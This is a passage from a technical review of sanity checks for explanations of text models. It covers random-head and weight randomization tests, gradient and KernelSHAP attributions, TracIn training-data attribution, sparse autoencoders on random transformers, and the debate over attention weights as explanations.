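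Reversed labels also reduce the number of texts used to compute each overlap figure. On IMDB, the trained DistilBERT and its random-headed copy agreed on only 18 percent of the reviews, so the overlap was computed on roughly 180 of 1,000 texts. On Bios, the random-headed models were right for only 1 to 3 percent of the biographies, so probably few texts were usable there too.

### Why the length of the gradient hardly notices the head

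A short calculation explains the gradient result. Let $h$ be the averaged vector that enters the head, $v$ the gradient of the class score with respect to $h$, and $J_t$ the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to token $t$'s embedding. The head affects only $v$, which is the same for every token in the text, and the encoder alone determines $J_t$. The token's gradient is $J_t^\top v$. If the head is random, so that the entries of $v$ are roughly uncorrelated with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the token's squared L2 score has the expected value

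$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J_t^\top v\rVert^2 = \sigma^2\,\lVert J_t\rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert J_t\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J_t$. This sum measures how strongly the token affects the encoder's output in any direction. The head contributes only the factor $\sigma^2$, which is the same for all tokens and doesn't change their order. Noise Sensitivity ignored the output layer of the Atari agents for the same reason, because it squared the changes before adding them up.

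If the encoder's output varies mainly along one direction $q$, the ranking doesn't change from one random head to the next. In that case $J_t \approx q\,a_t^\top$ for some vector $a_t$, and the score is $\lVert a_t\rVert\,|q\cdot v|$. If $\lVert a_t\rVert$ is 3 for "fantastic" and 0.5 for "it", a head with $q\cdot v = 2$ gives them scores of 6 and 1, and a head with $q\cdot v = -0.4$ gives them 1.2 and 0.2, so "fantastic" comes first both times. With signed scores, the second head would give −1.2 and −0.2, and "it" would come first.

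This may partly explain why KernelSHAP changed so much. Its scores keep their signs, so a head that reverses the labels also reverses the ranking. But it can't be the whole explanation. On SST-2, DistilRoBERTa with a random head was right 80 percent of the time, so its labels were not reversed, yet KernelSHAP's overlap was only 33 percent, compared with 62 percent between the two trained models.

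### Reconciling the two text studies

The experiments differ in what they randomized, how they scored tokens and how they compared explanations. Later studies that also randomized only the head help separate the effects of these differences.

| Study and method | Token score | Comparison | Result with a random head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokhlikyan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients | signed sum | cosine | median near 0 |
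| Zafar and colleagues, vanilla gradient | L2 norm | top-25% overlap | 69%, against 68% for a retrained model |
| Zafar and colleagues, Integrated Gradients | L2 norm | top-25% overlap | 50%, against 56% |
| Zafar and colleagues, KernelSHAP | signed | top-25% overlap | 29%, against 65% |

An unchanged encoder alone does not explain the disagreement, because the first step of the cascade that Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran also left the encoder unchanged. KernelSHAP's rankings also changed with the same random heads that left the gradient's ranking intact. The L2-norm rankings have not been tested when both the encoder and the head are random, which Zafar, Donini and colleagues suggested as an extension of their test.

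The overlap measure isn't enough to explain it either, since the same measure showed a large change for KernelSHAP. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) repeated both tests with the same measure on attention weights multiplied by their gradients, a score that can be negative. The overlap was 33 to 44 percent between retrained models, and 16 to 27 percent, not far above chance, between trained models and a model with untrained top layers.

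The L2 norm is the most likely cause, because it can't cancel or change sign as a sum over embedding dimensions did in the BERT cascade. The algebra and the pattern across methods support this explanation, but it remains an inference. Zafar, Donini and colleagues used the signed version of the gradient methods only to test which words affect the prediction, not in the overlap comparison. Computing both token scores and both similarity measures for the same models would settle the question.

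*Double Trouble*, by Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), also supports the role of signs. They randomized only the classification layer of fine-tuned BERT models and counted how many token scores changed sign under leave-one-out, which scores a word by how much the prediction falls when that word is deleted. About 71 percent of the tokens changed sign on SST-2 and 56 percent on e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

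Pham and colleagues also found that Input Marginalization is insensitive to the classifier for certain words. The method replaces a word with BERT's suggestions for that position and averages the predictions, weighted by the probability BERT gives each one. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.98. The method therefore replaces the word almost entirely with itself, so the word's score is close to zero for any classifier. It stayed close to zero when the researchers randomized the classifier three times. This insensitivity comes from the attribution method, much as it did when LIME used fixed superpixels on game screens.

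### Retrained models as a baseline

Zafar, Donini and colleagues treat the low overlap between retrained models as a failure of the attribution methods. They appeal to implementation invariance, which requires that two models computing the same function get the same explanation. But their models only agreed on most predicted labels, which is a much weaker condition. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that for any binary classifier one can construct another with the same labels everywhere but arbitrarily different gradients outside a tiny region around the decision boundary. If a gradient method explains these two classifiers differently, that reflects a real difference between them.

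Integrated Gradients satisfies implementation invariance by construction, so apart from numerical error, differences between the retrained models must explain why its overlap is only 56 percent. LRP does not satisfy implementation invariance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examined AttnLRP, a version of LRP with rules for attention layers that splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. Under this rule, if $y = x_1 x_2 x_3 = 24$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, a network that computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ gives the inputs relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12, while one that computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ gives them 12, 6 and 6, although the function is the same.

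They then built two small attention networks with the same weights, which multiplied the same matrices in a different order, and trained them to recognize handwritten digits. The AttnLRP scores of the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, while those of Integrated Gradients had a correlation of 1. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax step prevents this kind of reordering. The networks left that step out, so the result doesn't show how large the effect is in a text classifier. Invariance also doesn't make an explanation accurate, since the Integrated Gradients scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of deleting each pixel.

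As with the heartbeat classifiers, the overlap between retrained models is a useful baseline. For Integrated Gradients, the 50 percent overlap with a model with a random classification head is close to the 56 percent overlap between two trained models.

Studies differ on how much retraining changes an explanation. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) describes a similar experiment in which a different random start had a limited effect on the relevance scores, though the effect was larger for longer sentences. Zafar, Donini and colleagues' figures don't show this pattern. The vanilla gradient's average overlap was 67 percent on the long IMDB reviews and 63 percent on the short SST-2 sentences.

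Zafar, Donini and colleagues suggest two causes for the instability. One is redundancy, since several words in a review may praise the film and a model needs only some of them. The other is that deleting words creates inputs unlike the training data, on which a model's predictions may be erratic. Both are plausible for retrained models, but neither explains why a gradient ranking stays similar when the head is random, because the vanilla gradient deletes no words and redundancy should make two models disagree more.

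A more recent study is consistent with the redundancy explanation. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 models for each task that differed only in random seed, and selected models with equivalent accuracy. They explained the predictions with LRP and measured how well each model's explanation of a text correlated with the average explanation from the others. In an artificial task, the classes differed only in whether a ten-word sentence contained the name "John" or "James". The explanations were almost identical across 100 models and highlighted the name.

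When the researchers replaced "James" with a random word, so that the absence of "John" defined the second class, the correlation for that class dropped to about 0.7. An absent word can't receive a score, so the models spread small scores over the remaining words. The explanations were also more stable when the models distinguished astrophysics from mathematics abstracts, which have distinctive vocabulary, than when they separated news articles from opinion pieces. But the tasks also differed in language and text length, so vocabulary may not be the only reason.

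Explanation stability also depends on the model. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), logistic regression on linguistic features gave stable explanations but was less accurate than CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa. Li and colleagues instead trained the model to be less sensitive to small input changes and trained its attention to match its attributions. This raised the overlap between retrained models from 33–44 percent to 41–56 percent.

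All of these studies used encoders from the same generation as BERT and RoBERTa. Loncour and colleagues' experiment is recent, but it compares trained models with each other and doesn't include a random head. It is still unknown how the untrained model test would turn out on newer encoders.

### Fidelity scores on an untrained model

Zafar, Donini and colleagues also measured infidelity, which they define as the percentage of tokens one has to remove, highest score first, before the model's prediction changes. Lower values are better. Infidelity in the BERT cascade is a different measure, a squared error.

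For the random-headed models, the attribution methods had better infidelity than random token scores in 59 of 64 combinations of method, dataset and encoder. KernelSHAP did better in all 16 of its cases. For BERT on SST-2, KernelSHAP needed to remove 26 percent of the tokens, compared with 49 percent for random scores.

A model with a random head still computes a definite function of the text. A faithful attribution method should find the words that affect that function, so it should beat random scores on this model as on any other. The paper counts beating random scores here as another failure of the methods, but that conclusion doesn't follow.

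They are right, though, that anyone who uses a fidelity score should also compute it for an untrained model. On Bios with BERT, the vanilla gradient's infidelity was 28 percent for the trained model and 14 percent for the random-headed one. The random-headed model's predictions are easier to change, and the infidelity of random scores also fell, from 51 to 25 percent. Relative to random scores, the gradient did equally well on both models, with a ratio of about 0.55. Without this baseline, the random-headed model's explanations would seem twice as good.

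### Whole sentences instead of words

In the follow-up study, Zafar and colleagues tested whether scoring whole sentences would make explanations more robust. They repeated both tests on IMDB reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles with the same four encoders. A robust explanation should overlap more between retrained models and less between a trained model and one with a random classification head.

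For KernelSHAP, sentences did better than tokens in 8 of 12 cases on the first criterion and in 10 of 12 on the second. The four exceptions on the first criterion were all on the Wikipedia articles, which have 117 sentences on average. For Integrated Gradients, sentences also did better between retrained models in 8 of 12 cases, but in 10 of 12 cases they overlapped more than tokens with the random-headed model. Sentence length may explain this overlap, because the sentence scores for Integrated Gradients are sums of token scores, and a long sentence has more scores to add whether or not the head is trained.

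The follow-up also measured how much KernelSHAP varies over ten runs on the same model and text. On IMDB, the typical overlap between runs was 62 to 67 points higher for sentences than for tokens. Since no overlap can exceed 100 percent, the overlap for tokens was 38 percent or less in at least half the reviews. A review has about ten sentences, and KernelSHAP can cover nearly all of their 1,024 possible subsets, but it can sample only a tiny fraction of the subsets of more than 200 tokens.

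This variation is hard to reconcile with the earlier result for KernelSHAP on IMDB, where the average overlap between two *different* trained models was 50 to 75 percent. Both results would be consistent if KernelSHAP sampled the same subsets for both models in each pair. Two models with similar functions would then share much of the sampling error, while a trained model and one with a random head would not. If so, part of KernelSHAP's apparent sensitivity to the head is noise, and the 65 percent in the first study overstates how well it would agree across independent runs.

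Zafar and colleagues asked people to label texts with the top words highlighted, the top sentences highlighted, or no highlights. On IMDB, people were right 87 percent of the time without highlights, 84 percent with sentences and 80 percent with words. On the harder Wikipedia task, the figures were 62, 65 and 61 percent in the same order, and the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers describe sentences as significantly more effective than words, but the difference in accuracy between the two did not meet their own corrected threshold for significance on either task.

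## Word embeddings and randomized language models

The BERT cascade appears to have stopped just above the embedding layer, and the random-head experiments did not randomize that layer either. If part of a text explanation comes from the embedding layer alone, that part would remain after both randomizations, and a researcher could mistake it for a fault in the attribution method.

Extending the cascade one step further, to the embeddings, would measure their contribution directly. The nearest evidence comes from two other kinds of explanation: those that trace a prediction to the training examples behind it, and those that look for interpretable patterns in a language model's activations.

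### What random layers pass on

The embedding layer is a table with one row of numbers for each token, so a word gets the same vector wherever it occurs. Suppose the next layer multiplies these vectors by a random matrix $W$ with $n$ rows, whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. For the embeddings $a$ and $b$ of two words,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Wa)\cdot(Wb)\big] = n\,\sigma^2\,(a\cdot b)$$

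Multiplying vectors by a random weight matrix scales every dot product by the same factor on average, so it roughly preserves the vectors' relative lengths and the angles between them. With 768 rows of normally distributed weights, a vector's squared length typically differs from its expected value by only about 5 percent. Attention and ReLUs distort the lengths and angles, but residual connections also carry each token's embedding to later layers unchanged.

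Word identity passes through random layers even if the embedding table is random too. Two random vectors with 768 entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, so the layers above can easily tell two words apart. A trained table also encodes word frequency and relations between words, such as placing "good" near "great". Training changes a word's row mainly when the word occurs, so the rows of common and rare words end up with different properties, such as norm. These differences can affect Integrated Gradients scores even when every layer above the table is random.

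### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Training-data attribution scores each training example by its effect on one prediction. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test example $x'$ would rise if the model were trained without the training example $x$. TracIn follows the training process instead. A training step on $x$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla\ell(x)$, where $\ell$ is the loss, so the loss on $x'$ falls by about $\eta\,\nabla\ell(x)\cdot\nabla\ell(x')$. TracIn adds this up over saved checkpoints $c$ of the model:

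$$\mathrm{TracIn}(x, x') = \sum_c \eta_c\,\nabla\ell(x, \Theta_c)\cdot\nabla\ell(x', \Theta_c)$$

Examples with positive scores support the prediction and examples with negative scores oppose it.

These gradients have one entry per weight, which is too many for a large model, so most researchers use only the last layer. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argued that this is the wrong layer for text. The last layer's inputs have much in common across texts, so many training examples push its weights in opposite directions. These pushes largely cancel and the weights barely move, but each push still counts in full towards its example's score. As a result, most examples get large scores that do little to show which ones mattered. (The paper prints the formula with a minus sign, but its worked examples fit the version above.)

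The cancellation ratio is the total size of the individual updates to a model's weights divided by the distance the weights actually moved, so it is high when the updates largely cancel out. In a small convolutional network that sorted AG News articles into four topics, the ratio was about 6.6 times as high for the bias terms (constants added to each unit) as for the other weights. Leaving out the bias terms, which made up 102 of the more than 21,000 parameters, improved TracIn's scores.

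Yeh and colleagues tested the scores by removing the training examples with the highest or lowest scores for a test text, retraining the model and measuring the change in its output for the correct class. Removing supporting examples should lower this output, and removing opposing ones should raise it. On the small network, with scores from the embedding layer, removing supporting examples lowered the output by an average of 0.077 and removing opposing ones raised it by 0.045. With scores from the last layer, removing supporting examples lowered it by only 0.016, and removing examples scored as opposing also lowered it, by 0.032.

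They then built a version for large models, TracIn-WE, which uses only the gradients of the embedding table. A text gives non-zero gradients only in the rows of its own words, so the score is a sum over the words that two texts share:

$$\mathrm{TracIn\text{-}WE}(x, x') = \sum_{w\,\in\,x\cap x'} \frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial \Theta_w}\cdot\frac{\partial \ell(x')}{\partial \Theta_w}$$

Here $\Theta_w$ is the row for word $w$. The table shows results for BERT models fine-tuned on toxic comments, AG News and MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). The last column is a baseline that replaces the model's similarity between two texts with TF-IDF similarity, which measures shared words and gives rare words more weight.

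| Dataset | Examples removed | Last layer | Word embeddings | Shared words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | supporting | −0.013 | −0.100 | −0.067 |
| Toxic comments | opposing | +0.023 | +0.149 | +0.063 |
| AG News | supporting | −0.021 | −0.166 | −0.090 |
| AG News | opposing | +0.028 | +0.130 | +0.072 |
| MNLI | supporting | +0.006 | −0.198 | −0.004 |
| MNLI | opposing | +0.026 | +0.169 | +0.005 |

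The embedding scores performed clearly better on all three datasets. The MNLI figures are for a version that needs less compute and keeps only the ten words with the largest gradients in each text.

Word identity alone accounts for much of the result on two of the datasets. The baseline uses the model only for the derivative of the loss with respect to its outputs, but it had about half the effect of the embedding scores on AG News and between two fifths and two thirds of their effect on toxic comments. On MNLI, where a single "not" can reverse the answer, shared words were almost useless.

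The rest comes from the layers above the embeddings, because a gradient passes through all of them before it reaches the embeddings. In one set of MNLI examples, the gradients for "not" had a similarity of 0.34 between two sentences that have the same label and use the word to say that someone doesn't like something. The similarity was −0.12 when the labels differed, and −0.05 when the other sentence used "not only" without negating anything. The trained embedding vector of "not" would be the same in all four sentences.

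Yeh and colleagues also tested texts with little in common, using only the 5,000 of 50,000 training comments that shared the fewest words with the test comment. The embedding scores still did better than the last-layer scores, but the effects were much smaller (−0.018 and +0.026). The effects disappeared when the researchers left out common tokens, including the markers that open and close every text. This experiment worked only when the embeddings stayed fixed during training.

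In a weight randomization test of TracIn-WE, random weights would change the gradients in the formula but not the list of shared words. A pair of texts with no shared tokens scores zero under any weights, much as a black pixel does on MNIST, and a pair with many shared words has more terms that can produce a large score. An unsigned comparison would therefore probably find some similarity between the scores of a trained model and those of a random one.

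### The reply: cancellation is a poor guide

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested the cancellation argument on larger models, including Llama-3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. They mislabelled some training examples in eight standard language tasks, fine-tuned the models, and scored every training example separately with each group of layers. They then removed the lowest-scoring 30 percent of examples, retrained, and compared accuracy over ten random seeds.

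The embedding layer had the lowest average cancellation, 3.5 in Mistral compared with 20.5 in the classification head. But a layer's cancellation hardly predicted how useful its scores were. Its rank correlation with accuracy after retraining was between −0.3 and 0.3 for every group of layers. The share of mislabelled examples among those removed correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.4 to 0.7, when the researchers averaged scores in the usual way.

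They also proved that weights with extreme cancellation can improve the scores. For example, suppose a mislabelled example and a clean one have gradients of 1 and 2 for one weight, and −3 and 3 for another. The gradients for the second weight cancel exactly, so it doesn't move and its cancellation ratio is infinite. For a test example with a gradient of 1 for both weights, the first weight alone gives scores of 1 and 2. Both weights together give −2 and 5, which separates the two examples much better. The theorem proves only that this can happen, not how often it does, but that is enough to refute a rule that always discards such weights.

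The best layers depended on the model and the scoring method. For RoBERTa-Large, TracIn did best with the embeddings, as Yeh and colleagues would predict, but another method did even better with the top encoder layers. For Mistral, early and middle attention layers were best. The classification head was usually the worst choice, which agrees with the earlier paper. On Llama-3.2 1B, no method beat removing examples at random.

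The last layer's weakness came partly from how the researchers combined the scores. Averaging over test examples lets a few large scores dominate. When each test example instead voted for the training examples with its lowest scores, the classification head's TracIn scores rose from twelfth place to a tie for first on Mistral, and from tenth to second on RoBERTa.

Yeh and colleagues removed at most a few thousand examples to change the prediction for one text, while Vitel and Chhabra removed nearly a third of the data to improve overall accuracy. Vitel and Chhabra's reply therefore does not contradict the original deletion results, but it undermines the explanation for them and the general advice to use the first layer.

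### Similar examples under random weights

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, ran a weight randomization test on similarity-based explanations, which justify a prediction by showing the training example most similar to the input. They ranked all training examples by similarity to each of 500 test inputs, once with a trained model and once with a randomly initialized one, and computed the rank correlation between the two lists. They used two image datasets, two text datasets (AG News and TREC, a set of questions) and two tabular datasets.

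They also checked how often the most similar example belonged to the class the model predicted. The table gives the average over all datasets for some of the 14 similarity measures they tested.

| Similarity measure | Weight randomization test | Same class as the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the raw inputs | failed | 67% |
| Cosine of the last hidden layer | passed | 89% |
| Cosine of all hidden layers | failed | 87% |
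| Influence function | passed | 37% |
| Dot product of gradients | passed | 70% |
| Cosine of gradients | passed | 99.6% |

The raw-input measures fail automatically because they never use the model. The result for all hidden layers is more informative. The correlation was close to zero on AG News, with a recurrent network, and on the CIFAR-10 photographs. But it was above 0.7 on MNIST and on the tabular Vehicle dataset, and the researchers counted that as a failure overall. The same measure thus passed or failed depending on the data, and it passed on text. Word identity may survive random layers, but here it wasn't enough to preserve the ranking of whole articles.

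Passing the randomization test was also a poor guide to usefulness. The influence function passed, but it selected an example of the right class about half as often as comparing raw inputs did. Hanawa and colleagues found that it repeatedly selected a few training examples with very large gradients, whatever their class. The cosine similarity of gradients, which removes the effect of gradient size, performed best.

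### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector using only a few units, called latents, from a very large set. Researchers hope each latent corresponds to one concept the model uses, and they often ask another language model to describe the texts that activate it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to random models. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained new autoencoders for several versions of each.

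| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Randomized, embeddings kept | trained | random |
| Randomized, embeddings included | random, one fixed vector per token | random |
| Step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Control | a new random vector every time a token occurs | trained |

In the two randomized versions, the new weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced. "Embeddings" here includes the output table, which turns the final vectors into scores for the next token.

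To score a latent, the researchers gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model examples of text that activated the latent and asked the model to describe it. Using only that description, the model then predicted whether markers in other texts were on the right tokens. The score is the area under the ROC curve for these predictions, where 0.5 is chance.

For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped at most layers, and only the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest Pythia model. This fits earlier work on one-layer transformers, in which the scores distinguished trained models from random ones.

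Keeping the trained embeddings made little difference to the scores. On the autoencoder measures, both randomized versions were closer to the trained model than the Step 0 version was, probably because the researchers had matched the size of the trained weights. The scores collapsed in the control, which had fully trained weights outside the embeddings but no consistent vector for each token. The scores therefore depend heavily on each token having the same vector every time, which a random table provides as well as a trained one.

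The latents are consistent with this interpretation. In the models with random weights, many latents responded to a single token. Examples are "small" and "tasks" when the embeddings were trained, and "Stark" and "Christian" when the embeddings were also random. Such latents are easy to describe, so they score well. In the trained model, one latent responded to phrases about economic development, and another to punctuation in file paths and code. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in the trained model but not in the random ones.

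They offer a simple mechanism for why random layers don't destroy this structure. If an activation vector is a sparse combination of concepts, $x = Dz$, where $z$ has few non-zero entries, then a random layer gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The new vector is built from the same sparse list $z$ but with different directions, which an autoencoder can learn instead. In toy experiments, a random two-layer network even made word vectors easier to rebuild from a few units. The researchers leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve structure from the text or add some of their own.

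Heap and colleagues found a different kind of failure from Guided Backpropagation's. Adebayo and colleagues compared two explanations of the same image and found them nearly identical. Heap and colleagues trained a new autoencoder for each model and compared the autoencoders' scores, so the scores could match even if the latents were completely different. Their result is evidence against the scoring procedure. They say that autoencoders may capture much more from a trained model than from a random one.

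Testing a model that keeps its trained embeddings also differs somewhat from testing an untrained model. Heap and colleagues cite Zhong and Andreas, who trained only the embeddings of a transformer, left everything else random, and still got it to perform algorithmic tasks. The random network above the embeddings helps perform those tasks, so a faithful explanation should reflect its contribution.

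### Randomizing the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides which latents are active, and a decoder, which holds one direction per latent for rebuilding the activation. In two of their baselines, one of these parts kept its random starting values throughout training. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

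Most of the tests used activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model. According to the abstract, the baselines match fully trained autoencoders. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability and the trained autoencoders 0.90. On causal editing, in which the researchers change a fact in the model's output by altering latents, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72.

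This is true of the soft-frozen decoder, but that baseline is much less random than it sounds. Its directions have 2,304 dimensions, and two random vectors in that many dimensions have a cosine of about 0.02. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to that starting point, so the decoder still has a lot of room to learn.

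The fully frozen baselines did worse on several measures. They explained 58 and 60 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 percent for a fully trained autoencoder of the same type. In causal editing they scored roughly 0.57 to 0.63, against 0.72 to 0.74. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of the latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Sparse probing, which tests whether a single latent can predict a concept such as the topic of a news story, distinguished the baselines from the trained autoencoder least, and the frozen decoder matched the trained autoencoder's score of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match any concept by chance.

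Their synthetic experiment is stronger evidence that good scores can be misleading. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and almost all of the recovered features were among the most frequent. How often a feature occurs in the data can therefore affect whether an autoencoder finds it, even when no language model is involved.

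### Token attribution for generated text

How token attributions for generative language models respond to random weights appears to be an open question. In principle, the weight randomization test also applies to these models. A generative model computes a probability for every possible next token from the prompt and the text so far. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each of these steps as a classification over the vocabulary, so any attribution method for classifiers can explain it.

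The experimenter first has to decide which token to explain and which earlier tokens to score. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between scoring everything before the next token and scoring only the prompt, with the generated text held fixed. Someone who wants to know which part of a source document led to an invented fact in a summary needs the prompt scores, and could be misled by scores that also credit the summary's earlier words. This problem is worse in a randomization test, because a randomized model would generate different text. The test should therefore compare the trained and randomized models' attributions for the same target token after the same context.

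The embeddings raise a further difficulty. Let $e$ be the embedding of the last token before the target, and $u_y$ the row of the output table for the target token $y$. The residual connections carry $e$ to the top of the network, so if we leave out normalization, the score for $y$ contains the term

$$u_y \cdot e$$

whatever the layers in between compute. Gradient times input, summed over the embedding dimensions, gives this amount to the last token. If a test randomizes only the layers in between, as in the version of Pythia with its embeddings kept, the term stays exactly the same. A high score for the last token could then survive without any fault in the attribution method. Randomizing both tables as well would remove it.

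New attribution methods for generative models are evaluated in other ways. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik and colleagues (2026) combine second-order gradients with the effect of masking tokens, and report that their method is more faithful than existing ones and agrees more closely with human annotations. This agreement can't replace a randomization test, because a method that ignored the model and highlighted sensible words would also agree with the annotations.

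Some methods should pass almost by construction. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a prompt token by how much it raises the probability of the response $r$:

$$A_\mu = \log\frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\Pr(r \mid p \text{ without the value of token } \mu)}$$

The denominator averages over every token that could appear at position $\mu$, weighting each by the probability the model gives it in that context. The score depends only on the model's output probabilities. If random weights make the response about equally likely after any prompt, all scores fall to nearly zero.

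The same formula implies a limit that a randomization test wouldn't reveal. If the model gives the original token a probability of $b$ in its context, the denominator is at least $b\,\Pr(r \mid p)$, so

$$A_\mu \le \log\frac{1}{b}$$

For a word as predictable as "stepping" in "stepping stone", with $b = 0.98$, the score can't exceed 0.02, however much the response depends on the word. Input Marginalization has the same weakness, but its probabilities come from a separate model that doesn't change when the classifier is randomized. In the method of Shilpika and colleagues, randomizing the model also changes $b$, so the score could change and the method could pass the test even though it gives the word almost no credit in the trained model.

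## Attention weights in text models as explanations

A text model computes attention weights while making its prediction, so they need no extra calculations afterward, unlike gradient and perturbation methods. Many researchers have therefore treated the words with the highest weights as the reason for the prediction. Several papers from 2019 and 2020 disagree about whether this is legitimate. Their experiments resemble the randomization tests, but most of them change something other than the model's parameters or training labels and support different conclusions.

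### Three experiments that look alike

The weight randomization test for attention checks whether the attention weights for a text change when the model's parameters are randomized. Even if they do change, the prediction may not have depended on the words with high attention weights.

A permutation experiment keeps a trained model's parameters fixed, shuffles its attention weights among the words of a text, and checks whether the prediction changes. This measures how much that model's output depends on how its attention is distributed among the words. It can't show whether training determined the attention weights, since an untrained model's output can also depend on them.

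Retraining from another random seed measures how much attention weights vary between models of about the same accuracy. A large difference can mean that attention is an unreliable explanation, or that the two models rely on different words.

| Experiment | What changes | What the researcher compares | Result in attention's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight randomization | the model's weights | attention before and after | attention changes |
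| Permutation | the attention weights for one text | prediction before and after | prediction changes |
| Retraining | the random seed | attention of two trained models | attention stays similar |

### Shuffled and adversarial attention

The dispute started with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Its main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, the weights sum to 1, and the output layer classifies the weighted average of the hidden states. This model is much simpler than BERT, which has many attention layers.

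"Attention is not Explanation" used seven classification datasets, including film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge summaries. It also used questions about CNN news articles, the short artificial stories of bAbI, and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for the same task as MNLI.

"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention with the gradient and with leave-one-out scores. The average Kendall correlation (a rank correlation based on pairs of words) between attention and the gradient was between 0.08 and 0.47 with the LSTM, and between 0.48 and 0.84 with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

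The low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because attribution methods often disagree with one another. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median Spearman correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. For normally distributed scores, a Kendall correlation of 0.4 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.57. But Jain and Wallace also found that the gradient and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by 0.2 or more on average, so noise alone doesn't explain attention's lower agreement.

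The permutation experiment measured the median change in the predicted probabilities over 100 random shuffles of each test text's attention weights. For many texts the change was small even when one word held most of the attention. For one film review, which the model gave a 0.01 probability of being positive, the median change was 0.006.

Jain and Wallace then searched for adversarial attention, meaning weights as different as possible from the original ones that change the prediction by at most 0.01 in classification or 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference between the weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed about 0.69. For many texts, the search found weights close to that maximum. In one film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same.

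### Why the prediction hardly moves

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain this with a short calculation. Let $h_t$ be the hidden state of word $t$ and $\alpha_t$ its attention weight. The output layer is linear, so the score $z$ that determines the prediction is

$$z = w\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t + b = \sum_t \alpha_t z_t, \qquad z_t = w\cdot h_t + b$$

Here $z_t$ is the score the model would give if all the attention were on word $t$. The prediction is a weighted average of these word-level scores. If the scores are all similar, their average is similar too, whatever the weights are. For any other weights $\alpha'$, the change is at most

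$$|z' - z| \le \tfrac12\sum_t|\alpha'_t - \alpha_t|\;\big(\max_t z_t - \min_t z_t\big)$$

If "waste" has a score of −4.6 and "was" a score of −4.5, moving all the attention from "waste" to "was" changes the probability of a positive review from 0.010 to 0.011. The scores can be this close because an LSTM's hidden state for "was" also contains information from the rest of the review, including "waste".

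Tutek and Šnajder found that most hidden states contain the information needed for the prediction. When the classifier used just one word's hidden state, its average probability for its prediction was 0.89 on AG News, 0.71 on the film sentences of SST, and 0.57 on Anemia, where the task is to tell acute from chronic anemia in discharge summaries. Permuting the attention weights lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 3.9, 5.0 and 22.4 points respectively.

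They also added a training penalty for hidden states that differ too much from the embedding of their own word. On IMDb film reviews, F1 with the learned attention fell only from 88.3 to 87.1, but the loss in F1 from permuting the attention rose from 13.4 to 43.3 points. Adding layers to the ordinary LSTM reduced this loss from 13.4 points with one layer to 1.4 with three. Robustness to permuted attention therefore depends largely on the trained encoder.

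The clearest exception is the diabetes task, in which the model predicts from a discharge summary whether the patient's record carries the code for diabetes. Jain and Wallace found that altering the attention weights changed the prediction a lot for patients with the code but not for those without it. They attribute this to a few words that almost always indicate the disease.

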